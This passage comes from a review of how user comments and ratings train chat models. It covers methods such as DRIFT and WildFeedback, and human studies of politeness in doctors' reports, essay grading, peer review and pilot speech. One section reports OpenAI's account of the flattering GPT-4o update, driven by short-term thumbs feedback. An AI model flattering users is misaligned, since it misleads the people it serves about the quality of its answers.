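*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of labels but doesn't need a stronger model to write the better answers. The model in training reads the complaint and writes a new answer, which DRIFT pairs with the answer that drew the complaint. The process then repeats with the updated model. A model with 7 billion parameters improved from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users.

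Wang and colleagues compared DRIFT with SPIN, a method that uses answers users seemed satisfied with as its good examples. SPIN's score fell to 37.9. Many of these examples came from older ChatGPT models, and SPIN trained a newer model to prefer them to its own answers. That could explain the fall even if every user's thanks were sincere.

DRIFT relies on satisfaction only in a warm-up stage, which uses 491 cases where a user complained about one answer and seemed satisfied with the next. These cases could include a user who wrote "thanks, that'll do" after a second poor answer, though that answer may still have been better than the first. The larger risk is probably that DRIFT learns mostly about faults people are willing to complain about openly. Wang and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

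### Does the content of a complaint help?

A developer can use a complaint only as a sign that an answer was bad, or can also use what it says was wrong. Liu and colleagues compared these approaches by having GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests whose answers had drawn complaints, either from the request alone or from the request and the complaint together. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the new answers. The table gives the results for WildChat conversations, with new answers to random requests as a baseline.

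| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, with the complaint visible | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint's content helped on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, but hurt on WildBench, where requests are longer and more detailed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If so, developers who train a system to infer what polite critics leave unsaid should check that it still does what people explicitly ask.

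The labels were also unreliable. In conversations that people had labelled in full, the human labels matched only 26% of GPT-4o-mini's positive labels. Some of the genuine praise was also a problem, because users gave it to encourage a model to produce harmful material. Liu and colleagues didn't examine how many of the errors involved polite complaints.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback seemed noisy because researchers evaluated it badly. They planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, producing 2,000 flawed answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors unaided and 96% after reading a simulated user's correction. For 1,000 complaints from real conversations, it resolved 70% of the issues without seeing the complaint and 89% after seeing it.

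Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between the two revisions. When only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem, Gemini picked it 55% of the time for planted errors and 34% of the time for real complaints. They found that revisions written without feedback changed style more often, and that Gemini tended to favour stylistic changes over corrections.

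The experiment with planted errors is good evidence that automatic judges can fail to detect the value of feedback. The evidence from real conversations is weaker, because a revision counted as successful if it addressed the complaint, which favours whichever version was written with knowledge of the complaint. The automatic check of success also agreed poorly with human judgement, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

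Poor judging could explain part of what Liu and colleagues found. When their reward model compared the two kinds of new answer to WildChat requests, it scored the one based on the complaint higher only 9% of the time without the complaint in its input, and 44% of the time with it. Leaving out the complaint was therefore only part of the problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they only had models revise answers and didn't train any. They make a strong case that complaints contain useful information, although the best way to train on them remains unsettled.

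Neither study tested polite criticism. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed positive feedback before their experiment, which also removed any complaint that their labelling model had mistaken for praise. One of their results suggests that vague criticism is less useful to a model. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, fixed 49% of a sample of planted errors without help, 60% when the feedback only stated that something was wrong, 66% when it only named the problem, and 81% when it explained the solution. Off-record criticism such as "I had to read the last page twice" is often even vaguer, so much of its value may be lost even if a system recognises it as criticism.

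### Learning without a satisfaction score

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, skip the step of labelling replies. They take an answer the user has already replied to and ask how likely the model would have been to write each word of it if it had known the reply in advance. For the i-th token (a word or part of a word), the training signal is

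Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the answer and o is the user's reply. The top of the fraction is the token's probability with the reply in the model's context, and the bottom is its probability without the reply. Training raises a token's probability if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet, gets "YES, water is wet", and replies, "I said YES or NO only." The extra words are less likely given that reply, so A is negative for them and training lowers their probability.

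Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 WildFeedback conversations. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and it improved slightly on tests of knowledge, instruction following, and mathematics and coding. When they trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, the gains were smaller and the mathematics and coding score fell a little.

Politeness can still distort the signal in this method, even without a satisfaction label, because the model has to interpret the reply. As an invented example, suppose a blunt complaint about a story's ending cuts the probability of one of its words from 0.20 to 0.05. The signal is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4. If the user instead writes "maybe a little clearer" and the model takes it literally, the probability might fall only to 0.18, giving a signal of about −0.1. The polite criticism would still lower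 the word's probability, but its signal would be less than a tenth as strong. Any thanks in the same message might also reinforce parts of the story that the user didn't mention.

Kleine Buening and colleagues found that unrelated replies usually produce signals close to zero, but that the model sometimes treats a change of topic as mildly positive, so a user who gives up and changes the subject can produce a slightly positive signal. Silence produces no signal, so the researchers had to leave out about 6,000 of WildFeedback's 20,000 conversations because the user never replied to the first answer.

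In one experiment, language models played users with fixed preferences, and the trained model learned to suit one such user within a few hundred exchanges. The study did not test polite complaints, but repeating the experiment with a user who softens every complaint would show how much politeness slows the learning or misdirects it.

### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-down is clearer than a hint, but few people use the buttons. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers using a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs ratings on only 0.6% of about 36,000 turns. A language model labeled the sentiment of the developers' messages as negative in about 7% of turns and positive in about 1%. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand and agreed with 85% of the negative labels but only 69% of the positive ones.

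The sentiment of users' messages tended to match their thumbs ratings, but only 32 turns had both a rating and a message that wasn't neutral. That is too few to measure how often a user writes something kind and then presses thumbs-down.

Thumbs ratings can also mislead when they are sincere. In its account of the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI says the thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Before the launch, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

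Neither account mentions politeness. The users may have sincerely enjoyed the flattery, in which case their ratings matched what they privately thought at the time.

### How much a reply reveals

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, come closest to checking replies against what users actually thought. They used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them, and tested whether a model could detect their dissatisfaction from the next message they wrote. A model scores higher when it ranks messages that followed a dissatisfying answer above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores 17.8%, the share of such messages in the dataset.

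GPT-5.1 scored 26%, and a small model trained for the task scored 33%. Showing GPT-5.1 the answer that the user was replying to reduced its score to 20%, barely better than chance. The dataset is small, but the results suggest that dissatisfied users often show little sign of it in their next message.

Politeness is only one possible reason. Some users just state what they want next, like the one who replied "SHORTER" to a draft Instagram bio, and others move on to a new task. Saito and colleagues didn't separate these cases from softened criticism.

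The result supports discarding unclear replies in a pipeline like WildReward. It also suggests that WildReward's exceptions, the neutral replies it converts into approval, are risky, because some may come from dissatisfied users who didn't say so.

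## Measuring the gap between wording and private judgement

The chat-log studies suggest that dissatisfied users often show little sign of it, but they don't show how far polite wording raises a score. To measure that, a developer needs a comment and a private judgement from the same person about the same piece of work. The best evidence comes from people who judge other people: managers, teachers, peer reviewers and doctors who supervise trainees. Because all the studies in this section are about such people, they show how to measure the gap and how large it can get, but not its size for comments on an AI system.

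### The signed-error audit

In a signed-error audit, the critic first rates the work on a form that the person criticised will never see, then writes the comment. The system estimates the critic's approval from the comment, without access to the rating. The error is this estimate minus the private rating, so it is positive when the system overestimates approval.

The developer then averages the errors separately for work that critics privately considered good, middling and bad, because a single average can hide the problem. Suppose a system overrates bad stories by 2 points, rates middling ones correctly and underrates good ones by 2 points. If the three groups are the same size, the average error is 0 and the system looks unbiased. Averaging the absolute errors wouldn't reveal the pattern either, because the result would be the same if the system underrated bad stories and overrated good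 ones.

The groups should be based on the private judgement rather than the inferred score. Otherwise, a bad story with a kind comment would end up among the good ones, and the audit would miss the errors it was meant to find.

Bad work may also need a larger share of the sample. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, the average from 100 comments on bad work is accurate to within about 0.4 points. If only 5% of the work is bad, a random sample of 400 comments includes about 20 on bad work, and the margin grows to about 0.9 points.

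### Hedges and code words in doctors' reports

Hospitals already hold many comments paired with ratings, because supervising doctors report on each trainee at the end of a placement. In *Hedging to save face*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues (2015) coded 637 comment boxes from reports on first-year internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) at the University of Toronto. They used Brown and Levinson's categories and compared the highest-rated residents with the lowest-rated.

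The last column below, calculated from their percentages, gives the chance that a comment with a given feature is about a low-rated resident, assuming the two groups are equally common.

| Feature of the comment | Low-rated residents | High-rated residents | Chance of a low rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hedge | 94% | 71% | 57% |
| Expression of doubt, such as "I believe" | 67% | 44% | 60% |
| Opinion attributed to others, such as "no weaknesses were identified" | 39% | 23% | 63% |
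| Code word, such as "good" or "solid" | 41% | 15% | 73% |
| Compliment, such as "a real pleasure to work with" | 27% | 53% | 34% |
| Emphatic praise, such as "superstar" | 2% | about 33% | 6% |

A hedge distinguishes praise from criticism only slightly better than chance, because doctors hedge both. For example, one wrote that a resident had "an excellent knowledge base for his level of training". Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that writers also hedge to protect their own face, since other doctors will read the report and may disagree. A system that deducted points for every hedge would therefore mark down many of the best residents.

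The absence of a hedge is more informative. By the same calculation, a comment without one has only a 17% chance of being about a low-rated resident. Emphatic praise nearly rules out a low rating.

Code words have acquired a conventional meaning different from their literal one. In medical evaluations, "good" often means below average, so a word-scoring program like VADER would score it as praise even though it is one of the better signs of a weak resident.

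These figures probably make the features look more useful than they would be in practice, because the comparison leaves out the residents in the middle. Only 12 comment boxes were blunt throughout. The comments were also anonymous, so the researchers couldn't ask the writers what they had meant.

University teachers use "good" in a similar way. Reynolds, Hunt and colleagues (2004), in *Written Speech Feedback in the Basic Communication Course*, counted 1,119 pieces of praise in instructors' comments on students' speeches, more than all the criticisms and suggestions combined. Yet the average grade was a low B. One student complained that the form said "good, good, good" but she never got full points.

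The number of faults an instructor pointed out correlated more strongly with the grade (−0.51) than the amount of praise did (0.37). A system may therefore learn more from counting distinct faults than from measuring warmth. But Reynolds and colleagues classed all praise as politeness, so their counts don't show how much of it was insincere.

### What agreement between readers shows

Although the comments are vague, doctors can use them to rank residents consistently. In one test of the Toronto reports, four doctors from outside the programme read a year of comments on each group of 15 or 16 residents and ranked the residents in that group from best to worst. The reliability of their combined rankings averaged 0.85 for one year's intake and 0.91 for another.

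Reliability here is the share of the variation in the rankings that comes from differences between residents, rather than from disagreement between readers. With k readers it is

G = V / (V + E/k)

V is the variation between residents on which readers agree, and E is the variation caused by one reader's disagreement with the others. A coefficient of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For the first intake, a single reader's reliability was 0.60, so V was 0.60 of the total and E was 0.40. Averaging four readers divides E by four, to 0.10, which gives a reliability of 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or 0.86. This matches the reported figure apart from rounding.

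In *Cracking the code* (2017), twelve second-year residents used the comments to rank 48 residents from an earlier year, with four readers for each. The reliability of their rankings was 0.84, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of senior doctors. That correlation is about as high as the disagreement within each group allows, so trainees and senior doctors seem to have read the comments in much the same way.

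These figures compare readers only with other readers, not with the writers. If every supervisor called a weak but likeable resident "outstanding", the readers would all rank her highly and their reliability would be excellent. A ranking also can't reveal inflation that is the same for everyone.

Readers can agree closely even when they have little evidence. When the outside doctors saw only the first three reports on each resident, the reliability of a single reader was 0.66 for one intake and 0.60 for the other, compared with 0.60 and 0.73 when they saw the full year's reports. Yet three supervisors must know less about a resident than the nine or so who report over a year. Developers who have several people or language models label each comment should likewise not treat agreement as proof of accuracy, because the labellers may all make the same mistake.

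Some experienced readers doubt that they understand the code. For *Moving Beyond "Outstanding"*, Stone, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 directors of US neurology training programmes about the summaries that medical schools write for their students. Most found code words hard to interpret and wanted schools to stop using them. One couldn't tell whether a student whose summary mixed "outstanding", "excellent" and "good" was outstanding at everything or below average at most of it. Another pointed out that some writers may not know a code exists and could harm a student by accident.

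The directors have a harder task than the readers in Toronto, who compared residents from a single programme using several reports on each. The directors compare applicants from many schools, which grade differently and use the same adjectives in different ways. But Stone and colleagues recorded how confident the directors felt in interviews and didn't test how accurately they read the summaries.

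A chatbot's users probably resemble the many medical schools more than the single programme, so a system that learned from one group of critics that "good" means "poor" could misjudge another group that uses the word sincerely.

### When the ratings are inflated too

An audit needs ratings that reflect what critics think, and the ratings on trainees' reports often don't. *An Analysis of Written and Numeric Scores in End-of-Rotation Forms* (Anderson, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) examined 77,434 scores from three American residency programmes and found only 691 (0.9%) below the expected level. It also cites a surgery programme in which some residents who needed remedial training had never received a rating below "very good".

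The written comments were franker than the scores. Anderson and colleagues classed 14.6% of the comments as critical, but only 6.5% were both critical and specific enough to be useful. In the internal medicine programme, 7.8% of comments were critical but only 0.1% of scores were low. These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a supervisor can suggest an improvement to a resident who is performing at the expected level. But a developer who treated the scores as private judgements might conclude that the comments were too harsh and correct them in the wrong direction.

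Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, from "keep Mum about Undesirable Messages". People may delay the message, sugarcoat it or never deliver it. In *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments*, Scarff, Bearman and colleagues (2023) anonymously surveyed Australian dermatologists about this reluctance, and 61 of the 135 eligible replied. Eight of 45 admitted that in the past year they had given a trainee a higher rating than deserved, and six of 48 had avoided giving a fail they thought was warranted. Those six averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of discomfort with assessing people, compared with 2.4 for the others.

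Dermatologists who had recently given a trainee negative feedback also described how they did it. Of the 22 or so who answered each question, 18 emphasised positive things to make the trainee feel better, six put the criticism between two positive comments, five left out some of the weaknesses and four made the feedback sound nicer than it was. None avoided giving the feedback altogether, but this means little because the survey asked these questions only of people who had given some.

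Critics may also leave criticism out of the written record. Neurologists interviewed for *Perspectives and Experiences of Clinical Neurology Faculty Regarding the End-of-Rotation Assessment* were more willing to criticise students aloud than on the form. One kept in mind that "everyone's got to be above average" if they wanted a career in neurology.

Politeness can inflate a grade as well as soften a comment. In one psychology experiment, people graded essays privately before learning the writers' names, then sent each writer a grade. On average, they raised Sarah's grade by nearly a full letter but hardly changed Andrew's. An audit that used the sent grades would have missed this inflation, because both the grade and the comments Sarah received were kinder than the private judgement.

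A private rating can still be inaccurate. Scarff and colleagues cite a simulation in which 17.7% of assessors passed a trainee whom experts considered clearly unsatisfactory, even though the trainee was a stranger and the assessors didn't have to deliver the result. These assessors may have been sincerely lenient or missed the faults. A developer inferring rewards needs to remove only the extra approval that appears when the critic has an audience, because sincere leniency is part of the critic's actual opinion.

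### An experiment with hidden grades

Benoît, Perry and Reuben (2026), in *Performance-Feedback*, come much closer to a proper audit. They recruited people in Britain to write short essays about a picture and had 1,560 others evaluate them. Each evaluator graded ten essays from 1 to 5, knowing that the writers wouldn't see the individual grades, and then commented on one of the essays. Most evaluators addressed their comments to the writer, but 123 explained their grade in confidence. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, scored the sentiment of every comment from −1 to +1.

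For essays graded 1 or 2, average sentiment was about −0.4 in confidential comments and 0.0 in comments meant for the writer. The difference was smaller for essays graded 3 and disappeared for essays graded 4 or 5. A comment to the writer of an essay graded 2 was about as positive as a confidential comment on an essay graded 3. A system trained on the confidential comments to infer approval would therefore overestimate it by about one grade when reading comments meant for the writer of an essay graded 2.

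Across all grades, comments that the writer would see were 0.36 standard deviations more positive than confidential ones. The difference was 0.71 standard deviations for essays graded one standard deviation below average, but only 0.05 for essays graded one standard deviation above average. This fits Brown and Levinson's formula, which predicts more softening for more serious criticism. The researchers got similar results when they used Google's sentiment tool instead of GPT-3.5.

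Benoît and colleagues gave the two groups slightly different tasks, which could explain part of the gap. People explaining a grade of 2 have to say what lost the marks, while people telling a writer how well she did can reasonably mention her strengths. The grades weren't purely private opinions, because evaluators earned 50p each time their grade matched the most common one among nine others. An evaluator who disliked an essay might still have given it a 4 if he expected the others to like it.

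The confidential comments matter as much as the hidden grades, because an inaccurate system will overrate bad work even when nobody is being polite. In this experiment, sentiment had a correlation of 0.62 with the grade, so comments on essays one standard deviation below the average grade would typically be 0.62 standard deviations below average in sentiment. A model trained to predict grades as accurately as possible also allows for the noise in the comments, so its average prediction for these essays would be only 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.38 standard deviations below the average grade. It would therefore overrate them by about 0.6 standard deviations and underrate essays one standard deviation above average by the same amount.

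A developer can isolate the effect of politeness by running the same model on confidential comments and on comments that the recipient will see, then subtracting the average error for the confidential ones from the average error for the others. The developer should do this separately for each level of quality. Without the comparison, an auditor could blame politeness for errors that any noisy model would make.

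### Do recipients see through it?

Benoît and colleagues asked 561 writers what average grade they expected from their ten evaluators, before and after reading one evaluator's comments. Writers generally raised their estimates when that evaluator's hidden grade was higher than they had expected and lowered them when it was lower. They moved their estimates by an average of 0.46 points for each point of difference. The ideal was 0.53, since one evaluator's opinion is only a partial guide to the average of ten.

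Writers with middling expectations lowered them after reading comments that accompanied a hidden low grade, even though those comments were as positive as confidential ones about middling essays. This is better evidence than agreement between readers, because it compares readers' conclusions with the critic's hidden grade. It suggests that softened comments still contain much of the critic's judgement, and that a literal sentiment score misses some of it. Whether language models can recover that judgement is a separate question. The result is an average, and the researchers never asked writers to guess the grade, so it doesn't show how often individual writers were misled.

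Workplace research is less reassuring. *The illusion of transparency in performance appraisals* (Schaerer, Kern and colleagues, 2018) reports six studies with 1,883 people, using real appraisals at one organisation and role plays with students and online participants. Managers overestimated how accurately employees understood their feedback, especially when it was negative. When the researchers pooled their results, including 11 unpublished studies, the effect was 0.43 standard deviations, usually considered moderate. They traced the misunderstanding to managers' indirect wording rather than to wishful thinking by employees.

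Both findings can be true, since employees may realise that an appraisal is bad news without realising how bad it is. The measures also differ. Schaerer and colleagues compared employees' understanding with what managers expected them to understand, while the essay experiment compared writers' beliefs with a grade.

The managers' mistake also suggests that much softening is unintentional, and two of the experiments support this. According to the Advisory Board (2019), managers who were warned that employees might not see the evaluation as they did gave much more accurate feedback, and the gap in perception disappeared. *Are you sugarcoating your feedback without realizing it* describes another experiment, in which managers communicated more accurately when they could earn $10 if the employee correctly estimated their rating. A developer therefore can't replace the private rating by asking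 critics whether their comment was clear, because critics who softened it too much may well think it was clear.

An audit should also include work that drew no comment. The University of Portsmouth (2026) reports an online experiment with 2,620 people in which a quarter of those playing managers chose not to share feedback with their workers, even when it was positive. If users of an AI system behave similarly, a developer who treats silence as either disapproval or approval will sometimes be wrong.

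### Where the gap is small

Critics don't always soften what they write. Academic journals often let reviewers send confidential comments to the editor along with the review the author will read. O'Brien, Artino and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency in peer review*, compared the two in 86 reviews that recommended rejecting a paper at a medical education journal. They judged that the tone matched in 91% of cases and the content in 80%.

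Those percentages somewhat overstate the agreement, because O'Brien and colleagues counted a review as matching if the reviewer had written nothing to the editor. Among the 48 reviews with a confidential comment, the tone differed in 7 and the content in 17. In all 7, the reviewer was harsher in the comment to the editor than in the comments to the author. One group of reviewers told the editor that a manuscript was "not suitable for publication" while sending the authors suggestions for improving it.

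Even so, most reviewers who wanted to reject a paper were about as critical to the author as to the editor. Authors at this journal expect criticism and don't learn who reviewed their work, so a frank reviewer has less to lose than a doctor who will work with the trainee again. A correction based on hospital reports or essay feedback could therefore be too large for comments like these and lead a system to mistake honest approval for disguised criticism.

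## Whether people are polite to machines, and how power matters

Chatbot users seem to have even less reason than journal reviewers to soften their criticism. They don't have to work alongside the chatbot afterwards, and most presumably don't expect a harsh comment to upset it. If people do criticise machines bluntly, a correction for politeness based on how they criticise one another will be too large.

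Researchers have studied politeness towards computers since the 1990s. Most of their experiments collected ratings rather than written criticism, so they provide only indirect evidence about how to interpret written comments.

### A computer that asks about itself

People who didn't enjoy a meal will often tell the chef it was good but be more honest with a friend. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people are polite to a machine in the same way. Thirty people worked with a text-based computer and then evaluated its performance, either on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave more positive and more uniform ratings than the other two groups. A second experiment, with 30 people and computers that spoke, had the same result.

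*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the procedure in more detail. The computer taught each student 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test, and told everyone that they had answered 8 of the 12 questions correctly. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, which made the polite answer obvious. On a scale from 1 to 9, ratings averaged 5.6 when students gave them on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one.

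These experiments supported the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines that give social cues, even though they know the machines aren't people. If so, a chatbot that asks "How did I do?" would get a kinder answer than a separate survey.

But each group had only ten people. Judging from the statistics Heyselaar reports, the true difference could have been from about 0.4 to 1.8 points.

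### Replications

Heyselaar repeated the desktop experiment with 132 people in the Netherlands, most of them young women, and left out the paper questionnaire. Ratings averaged 5.7 on both computers. This result rules out a difference as large as the original one (about 1.6 standard deviations), but not one of up to about 0.3. The experiment could therefore have missed a politeness effect only slightly weaker than the 0.36 that Benoît and colleagues found for comments on essays.

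Heyselaar also points out that people now expect devices to share data, so the Dutch students may have been polite on both computers. Both averages fit this explanation because they are close to the 5.6 that the original students gave when they were supposedly being polite. But the averages would fit equally well if the Dutch students had sincerely liked the tutor a little more than the original students did.

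Heyselaar favours the explanation that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that the effect has disappeared among people aged 18 to 29 but persists among older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51. It attributes the difference to familiarity, although generations also differ in other ways, including their manners. Whatever the cause, a system that learns from both groups could overestimate the older users' approval and come to favour whatever they ask for.

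*Media Equation Revisited* kept the basic design but changed the machine. In this study, 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character, and then evaluated him. Some answered questions from Max, some filled in a paper questionnaire while facing him, and some filled it in in another room. People rated Max as more competent when he asked the questions than when they wrote their answers in front of him, and the researchers ruled out the possibility that people were thinking of Max's programmer. But the other three scales showed no clear difference, and when a study uses several scales, one such result can easily arise by chance.

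In a 2018 German experiment, 108 people learned facts from a smartphone and then rated it on that phone, on another laboratory phone, or on their own phone. Ratings on the two laboratory phones, the comparison closest to the original experiment, were about the same. Ratings on people's own phones averaged about 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.9 on the phone being rated. The researchers suggest that people felt a kind of loyalty to their own phone. People may also feel freer to be honest on a device they own.

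An experiment published in 2020 found no clear evidence that people rate a robot more politely when they give the rating to the robot itself, although a robot's face and gestures should bring out more politeness than a phone does. The 107 students, from a military university in Munich, chatted briefly with a humanoid robot, then rated it aloud to the same robot, a different robot or a tablet. Their likability ratings averaged 3.1, 2.8 and 3.1 respectively on a five-point scale, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as a failed replication of the 1999 study and lists no others, so it omits Heyselaar's.

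These experiments cast doubt on the large effect of the 1990s, but they don't rule out a small one that varies with the machine and the user. They are also a weak test of softened criticism, because people need to soften their opinion only when they have a complaint. The robot's chat about pets and favourite colours went well, with an average quality rating above 4 out of 5. A stronger test would have a machine do a task badly, then compare what people write to it with what they write about it in confidence.

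### Politeness towards conversational AI

Chatbots give far more social cues than 1990s desktop computers did, so findings about those computers may not apply to chatbots. Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, measured politeness in the messages of 1,684 people who completed a series of text-based tasks with a conversational AI system. Politeness declined over time, with a brief recovery at the start of a second task, and it declined faster than in an existing set of conversations between people.

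That comparison is suggestive at best. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to talk to a human or an AI, so the two sets of conversations may have differed in other ways. The researchers also measured polite wording in general, including greetings and thanks, so the decline doesn't show that complaints became blunter.

If complaints do become blunter as a conversation goes on, a system could infer that its answers are getting worse when the user is only becoming less polite. Suppose a user privately rates every answer in a long conversation 4 out of 10. If politeness adds 3 points to her early comments and 1 point to her late ones, the system will infer that its answers fell from 7 to 5. It might then learn to avoid whatever it tends to do late in conversations, such as giving more detail.

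Lazebnik and colleagues randomly varied the AI's icon, and people stayed polite for longer when it had a human face. A developer who tests a new avatar by comparing the sentiment of users' comments could therefore see sentiment improve even if the answers are no better. Younger people were less polite overall. Frequent users of AI also seemed less polite, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. The adjusted result doesn't fit well with the idea that familiarity makes people ruder to machines.

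Novelty may still matter for other social reactions to chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated an earlier experiment on chatbots that write in a conversational, human style. The style still gave people a stronger sense of social presence, but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment.

The best-controlled comparisons between people and machines change only what participants are told about their partner. Shechtman and Horowitz had participants hold a typed conversation with a computer that gave everyone the same scripted replies. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person in the next room. Those who believed this showed more social behaviour towards their partner than those who knew it was a program.

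Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) made a similar comparison using a job interview in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*. Forty students answered ten recorded questions from a distorted voice, which the researchers described as either a person or an artificially intelligent program. The students smiled during about 13% of their answers to the "person" and 8% of their answers to the "computer", and filled silences in 47% of answers to the "person" and 28% to the "computer". So people make less social effort for a machine, though they still make some.

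The students' ratings of the interviewer didn't clearly depend on the label. But the students gave these ratings on forms the experimenter handed out afterwards, so they had little reason to be polite to the interviewer. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest difference.

### Who has power over whom

A comment on an AI system can have readers besides the system itself. Brown and Levinson's formula adds distance, power and seriousness (W = D + P + R), and the value of P depends on who the critic imagines will read the comment.

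| Critic | Likely audience | Audience's power over the critic | Predicted softening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The system | Very low | Little |
| User who regards the system as an expert | The system | Low to moderate | Some, mostly as self-doubt |
| Paid rater | The employer or platform | High | A lot, if the employer seems to want praise |
| Participant in a developer's study | The developer | Moderate to high | A lot |

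Suppose a user and a paid rater both find a serious fault in a story, with R = 4 (the numbers are invented). If the user has D = 1 and P = 0, the weight is 5. If the rater has D = 3 and P = 4, it is 11. The rater would then comment much more gently despite sharing the user's opinion of the story, and a system trained on both comments would overestimate the rater's approval more than the user's.

#### Ordinary users

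A user can interrupt a chatbot, correct it or close the window, and the chatbot can do little in return. Consumer researchers use the term "servant perception", which appears in the subtitle of *AI Communication Tone and Consumer Judgment*. The formula therefore predicts that users will criticize chatbots bluntly. Complaints do far outnumber praise in the chat logs, but we can't tell from that how many of the other replies were softened complaints.

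The formula also assumes that the hearer has face to lose. If users think a chatbot has none, a more serious fault shouldn't make them gentler, so the extra kindness that critics show towards bad work should mostly disappear. That would make comments to machines easier to interpret than comments to people.

Any politeness that remains could be habit, or it could be meant to protect a person behind the machine. In the robot experiment, students rated how much they had thought about "the human behind the machine" at an average of 3.3 on a five-point scale. Users might also be protecting their own face, since they may suspect that someone at the company will read what they write and want to seem reasonable to that person. None of these experiments separated the three motives, though the experiment with Max tried to rule out politeness to the programmer.

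#### The system as an expert

The balance of power changes when someone asks an AI system about a subject they don't understand. A patient who doubts a chatbot's explanation of a test result might write, "I'm probably misunderstanding, but I thought a high reading was bad." The system can't force its view on her, so it has less power over her than a boss would. She may still defer to it because she thinks it knows more.

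In this case, she is mainly protecting her own face, because she would look foolish if she confidently corrected the system and was wrong. She may also be sincerely unsure, so a developer shouldn't automatically treat "I'm probably misunderstanding" as a disguised complaint.

*It's only a computer* (2014) hypothesizes that people in clinical interviews will worry less about the impression they make if the interviewer is a virtual human, which is a reason to expect less of this self-protection with a machine. If the same is true of criticism, users may admit confusion to a chatbot more readily than to a doctor. But the hypothesis may not extend to telling an expert that it is wrong, which is different from talking about oneself.

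Aharoni and Fridlund come closest to testing a machine with authority, because their interviewer decided whether the student got the job. Students still smiled less at the "computer" than at the "person" with the same power. So people don't seem to defer to a machine as they do to one another just because it has power, at least when the job is imaginary. The students had no occasion to criticise the interviewer directly, so the experiment can't show whether they would have softened a complaint.

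### What junior pilots say to captains

Research on aircrews tests power's effect on criticism more directly, although it concerns people talking to people. In *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, Fischer reports studies from the 1990s, done with Judith Orasanu of NASA, on how pilots correct each other's mistakes. Fischer and Orasanu gave 157 American airline pilots eight written scenarios and asked them to write exactly what they would say. Captains read about errors by a first officer, the junior pilot, and first officers read about the same errors by a captain.

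In one scenario, the other pilot is flying towards a thunderstorm. The most direct response is a command, such as "Turn 30° right." The least direct is a hint, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean," where "return" means the storm's image on the weather radar. Captains used commands about three times as often as first officers, and first officers used hints about three times as often as captains. Both groups wanted the same change of course, so the difference fits the power term in Brown and Levinson's formula.

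A system that scores sentiment could miss the criticism of the captain in the first officers' hints. "Looks mean" describes the weather, so even a system that scored "mean" as negative would attach that score to the storm. To classify the remark as a correction, the system would also need the information that a captain should steer around storms.

Fischer repeated the study with 376 pilots from three European countries and found the same pattern, with a smaller gap between captains and first officers. In a separate comparison of male and female American pilots, rank mattered more than gender.

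#### When serious errors get blunter criticism

Brown and Levinson's formula was less accurate when the researchers varied how embarrassing the error was. It predicts more indirect criticism of an embarrassing mistake, such as flying at the wrong altitude, than of a minor oversight. American captains used more hints for embarrassing mistakes, but they also used more commands. First officers tended to become more direct when the risk was low, but used more hints for embarrassing mistakes when it was high.

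Danger had a clearer effect on how directly crews spoke. As the risk in a scenario rose, commands went from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. First officers still hinted more than they did anything else, but their direct requests rose from 24% to 47%, mainly because they used more statements of shared duty, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now."

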